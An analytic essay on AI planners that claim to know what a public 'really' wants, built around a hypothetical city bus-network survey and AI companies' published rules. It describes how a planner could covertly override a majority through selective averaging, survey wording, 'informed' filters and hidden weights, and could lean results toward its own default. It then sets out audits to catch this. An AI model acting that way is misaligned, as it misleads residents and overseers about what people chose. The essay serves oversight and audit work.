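Berlin adds that people have often identified the real self with a larger whole, such as a church, a nation or a state. A system that serves a public can easily do the same. It might report that "the city wants" the frequent network after overruling most of the city's residents.

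A planner's report can present paternalism as obedience by changing one verb. "Residents would support the frequent network if they had seen the clinic records" is a forecast, which the city can test by showing them the records. Changing this to "Residents support the frequent network" makes it a claim about the present, which is false if only 44 per cent do.

### When an informed view is a fair thing to appeal to

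If designers refused every appeal to what people would want with better information, they would hold people to plain mistakes. Suppose a printer swaps the labels on the two maps in the bus survey. A resident ticks "Network A" because the map beside it shows a bus on her street, but that map belongs to Network B. A planner that counted her answer for Network A would be following the printer's error. She would want the city to count it for Network B, and the city can confirm this by asking her.

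People can give permission in advance. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which someone authorises a system to help them act on their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. A resident who is saving money might tell the city's travel app to book buses for her on weekdays even when she asks for a taxi. If the app then refuses her a taxi, it is following her earlier instructions over her latest wish, but she should still be able to withdraw those instructions.

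This reply to Berlin works well for individuals, but it covers fewer cases when a system serves a public. Of the 300 residents who wanted many routes but were mistaken about the streets, only 90 changed sides when they saw a correct map. A planner that had silently "corrected" all 300 answers would have been right about the 90 but would have impersonated the other 210. The 90 also could not have authorised the planner to reinterpret anyone else's answer.

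An appeal to people's informed view is therefore safest when someone who does not know which answer the planner prefers can identify the mistake, and the people who made the mistake accept the correction once they hear it. The swapped maps meet both conditions. A claim that residents would value short waits more if they thought harder meets neither until the city asks them. There may also be no single informed answer to find, a point Infante and colleagues made in arguing against the idea of an inner rational agent.

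### Four places where overriding can hide

A planner can reverse a majority without inventing figures, through choices that every survey-based system has to make.

A planner can present paternalism as obedience by changing the period over which it averages public support. Suppose the city normally uses a three-month average. Support for the frequent network drops from 54 to 44 per cent and stays there for four months, which brings the average down to 44. The planner then switches to a twelve-month average, which is 50.7, and the city announces that most residents have preferred the frequent network over the past year. The arithmetic is correct, but a majority has opposed the network for the past four months.

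The planner can also choose the survey's wording. A report that quotes only the 58 per cent from the most favourable of the city's three fair wordings hides how support varied with the wording. If a language model drafts the survey, nobody may notice that there was a choice. Every month the model might open with the benefit of shorter waits, and staff might approve each draft because it is accurate.

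A planner that counts only "informed" residents must define "informed", and the definition can determine the winner. Suppose it could use either of two quizzes, both about relevant facts. If the quiz covers which streets each network would serve, 400 of the 440 supporters of the frequent network pass, but only 260 of the 560 supporters of many routes do, so the frequent network wins with 61 per cent. If the quiz covers how much further people would have to walk, 190 supporters of the frequent network and 460 supporters of many routes pass, so the frequent network loses with 29 per cent.

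Finally, a system can override people's wishes covertly through its estimate of their interests. Suppose the planner gives the frequent network 70 points for health and 40 for convenience, and the many-routes network 50 and 55. If both count equally, the frequent network wins 110 to 105. If convenience counts double, the many-routes network wins 160 to 150. The city might publish the first result as "the network that best meets residents' needs", and residents couldn't tell that it depended on a weight nobody had asked them about. Political opinions can enter the estimate in the same way, as they did with Fulay and colleagues' simulated trustees.

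With two averaging periods, three wordings, two quizzes and two sets of weights, the planner can calculate 24 results from the same surveys. An official could probably find a majority for either network among them and publish only that result. If the city publishes all 24, residents can see how many of them the frequent network wins.

### Tests an outsider can run

An auditor can begin by checking whether the city fixed its rule before the answers came in. The city would publish the averaging period, the wordings, the quiz and the weights, with a date, before each survey. This exposes a planner that lengthens its average after an unwelcome drop, but not a bias that designers built in. A designer who likes the present network can choose a twelve-month average while most residents still agree, knowing that it will slow any later change. The test is also weaker if the rule allows the planner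 to set aside "exceptional" surveys, because the planner can then decide later which ones to ignore.

An auditor should also check whether the planner would have delayed as long if support had swung the other way. The auditor does this by running the planner on a mirrored record, which swaps the two networks' figures for each month. If the planner kept the frequent network for four months after support fell to 44 per cent, it should keep the many-routes network just as long after an equal fall. With a language model, the auditor also has to swap the networks' descriptions in some runs, because the model may respond to the phrase "frequent buses" wherever it appears.

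Unequal treatment is sometimes reasonable. The city may demand more evidence for selling a depot than for keeping it, because a sale is hard to undo, but it should give that reason in advance. The mirrored record can also miss a rule that has the same wording for both sides but favors one in practice. Suppose support for the frequent network comes in short bursts, when bad weather makes waiting miserable, while support for many routes builds slowly. A rule based on a long average will filter out most of the bursts but eventually respond to the slow rise.

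Publishing both the raw and the adjusted results lets residents see which step changed the outcome. The city could list every step.

| Step | Support for the frequent network |
|---|---|
| Answers as residents gave them | 44% |
| After giving under-represented age groups more weight | 45% |
| After removing careless respondents | 47% |
| After counting each misinformed resident as half a person | 54% |

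The majority appears only after the last step, so residents know to ask why the city halved those answers. But the list begins with the raw figure, which the planner may already have influenced through a one-sided question or a persuasive assistant. The list also leaves out any question the planner decided not to ask.

The public should be able to overrule an adjustment. For example, whenever the adjusted result differs from the raw one, 2,000 signatures within a month could force a council vote. If residents keep overturning the planner's adjustments, the planner is a poor judge of what they would accept. If they never do, the city learns much less, because residents may not know that an adjustment took place, so the city could also ask a random sample of them whether they accept each adjustment.

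This power needs a limit, because without one a majority could use it to cut the midnight bus. The city should say in advance which services it will protect regardless of what the majority wants. It should count these as protections for a minority instead of hiding them among the adjustments.

### Whether the adjustments lean towards the system's own view

A system that presents its own opinions as the public's will tend to change results in the direction it already favoured. To check for this, auditors first need to know the system's default, the option it picks when it has no information about the public. They can ask the system for it in several wordings before each survey and record the answers. They then list every decision that an adjustment changed and count how many moved towards the default.

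Suppose 17 out of 20 did. If each change were equally likely to go either way and none affected the others, there would be 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely patterns. Exactly 17 changes move towards the default in 1,140 of these patterns, 18 in 190, 19 in 20, and all 20 in just one. That makes 1,351 patterns, so the probability of 17 or more by chance alone is

1,351 / 1,048,576 = 0.0013,

or about 0.13 per cent.

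The city should ask for a reason for each of the 17 changes, but the figure does not prove wrongdoing, because the default may be right. For example, a planner's default might be to keep buses off a bridge that inspectors have found to be cracked. If residents answered before they heard about the crack, correcting for their missing information would rightly move several routes towards the default.

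The figure of 0.13 per cent can also be far too low. With only two options, an adjustment can move the outcome towards the default only if the raw result went against it. If residents disagree with the default in 80 per cent of decisions, about 80 per cent of the changes made by a planner that reversed results at random would be towards the default. Such a planner would have about a 41 per cent chance of making 17 or more of 20 changes in that direction. Auditors therefore need the raw results of all the decisions, including those the planner left alone.

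Related decisions should not count separately either. If one change to the quiz reversed the results for 12 neighbouring routes, those 12 reversals are closer to one event than to 12 independent ones.

If the lean remains after these checks, auditors can investigate its cause. They could give a new sample of residents a briefing on the relevant facts, checked by supporters of both options, and see whether the residents' unadjusted answers shift to match the planner's adjusted results. They could also run the same adjustments with a second AI model that has a different default. If each model moves the results towards its own default, the adjustments probably reflect the models' defaults more than the residents' opinions.

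Counting changed outcomes works poorly for a planner that seldom intervenes. If it overrides residents three times in a year and moves towards its default each time, there is a 12.5 per cent probability of that pattern occurring by chance, even if those were the year's three biggest decisions. The count can also flag planners that have no lean. A regulator who tested 1,000 such planners would still expect about one to move towards its default in 17 out of 20 changed outcomes.

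### What AI companies' rules say about overriding people

AI companies have begun to publish rules on how far their models may act for a user's own good. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* assigns each rule a level of authority. OpenAI says it puts as many rules as possible at the lowest level, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". Users can override these rules implicitly. For example, if someone asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the rule against swearing no longer applies. OpenAI also commits to not letting anyone use its models to manipulate people, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes.

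In its 2026 account of these rules, OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue independently. If the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. OpenAI also wants models to depart from truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed, so that the departure is visible.

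According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should interact with teenagers and handle false premises. Special rules for teenagers are open paternalism, since anyone can read them and object.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, says Claude should consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Users keep the right to decide matters within their own lives. If a programmer wants to fix a bug in a way that Claude considers unwise, Claude can say so but should then do it the programmer's way. Claude should also avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and ask when a request is ambiguous.

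Claude's constitution accepts people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. This standard depends on what a person would think under better conditions, which is the kind of claim that Berlin allowed but distrusted. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said that they want to improve, because Claude then has their own statement to go on. Claude may also infer, without any such statement, that relying on it is not in someone's interest. If it then gives less help without saying so, the person cannot correct the inference, so Claude should tell them what it has assumed.

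Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, although they acknowledge that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. A bus planner that judges each survey afresh is hard to audit, because it has no rule that an auditor can confirm the city fixed in advance. However, Askell and colleagues also say that rules make the most sense where errors are severe, or where a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Both conditions fit a planner that makes hard-to-reverse decisions for a whole city while bus companies and campaigners try to influence it.

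The right to decide matters within one's own life is also less helpful when people share the result. Under that right, Claude should respect a programmer's choice about the programmer's own code, but a resident who chooses a bus network is choosing for everyone else too. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that some people may want a system that simply follows instructions, while others may choose one that supports their long-term development. Residents who share one bus network cannot each choose a different planner, so they would need to vote on the planner's goals.

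Residents may not be able to see what the city has told the planner to do. OpenAI promises transparency about important rules to people who use its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages but does not require organisations that build on its models to do the same. Anthropic tells Claude to assume that users may not see the instructions of the organisation whose product they are using. If a city instructed its planner to treat every wish for many routes as a misunderstanding, residents would not find that instruction in either company's published rules, so the city would have to publish it with the survey results. Auditors would still need to test what the planner does, because both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as the rules intend.
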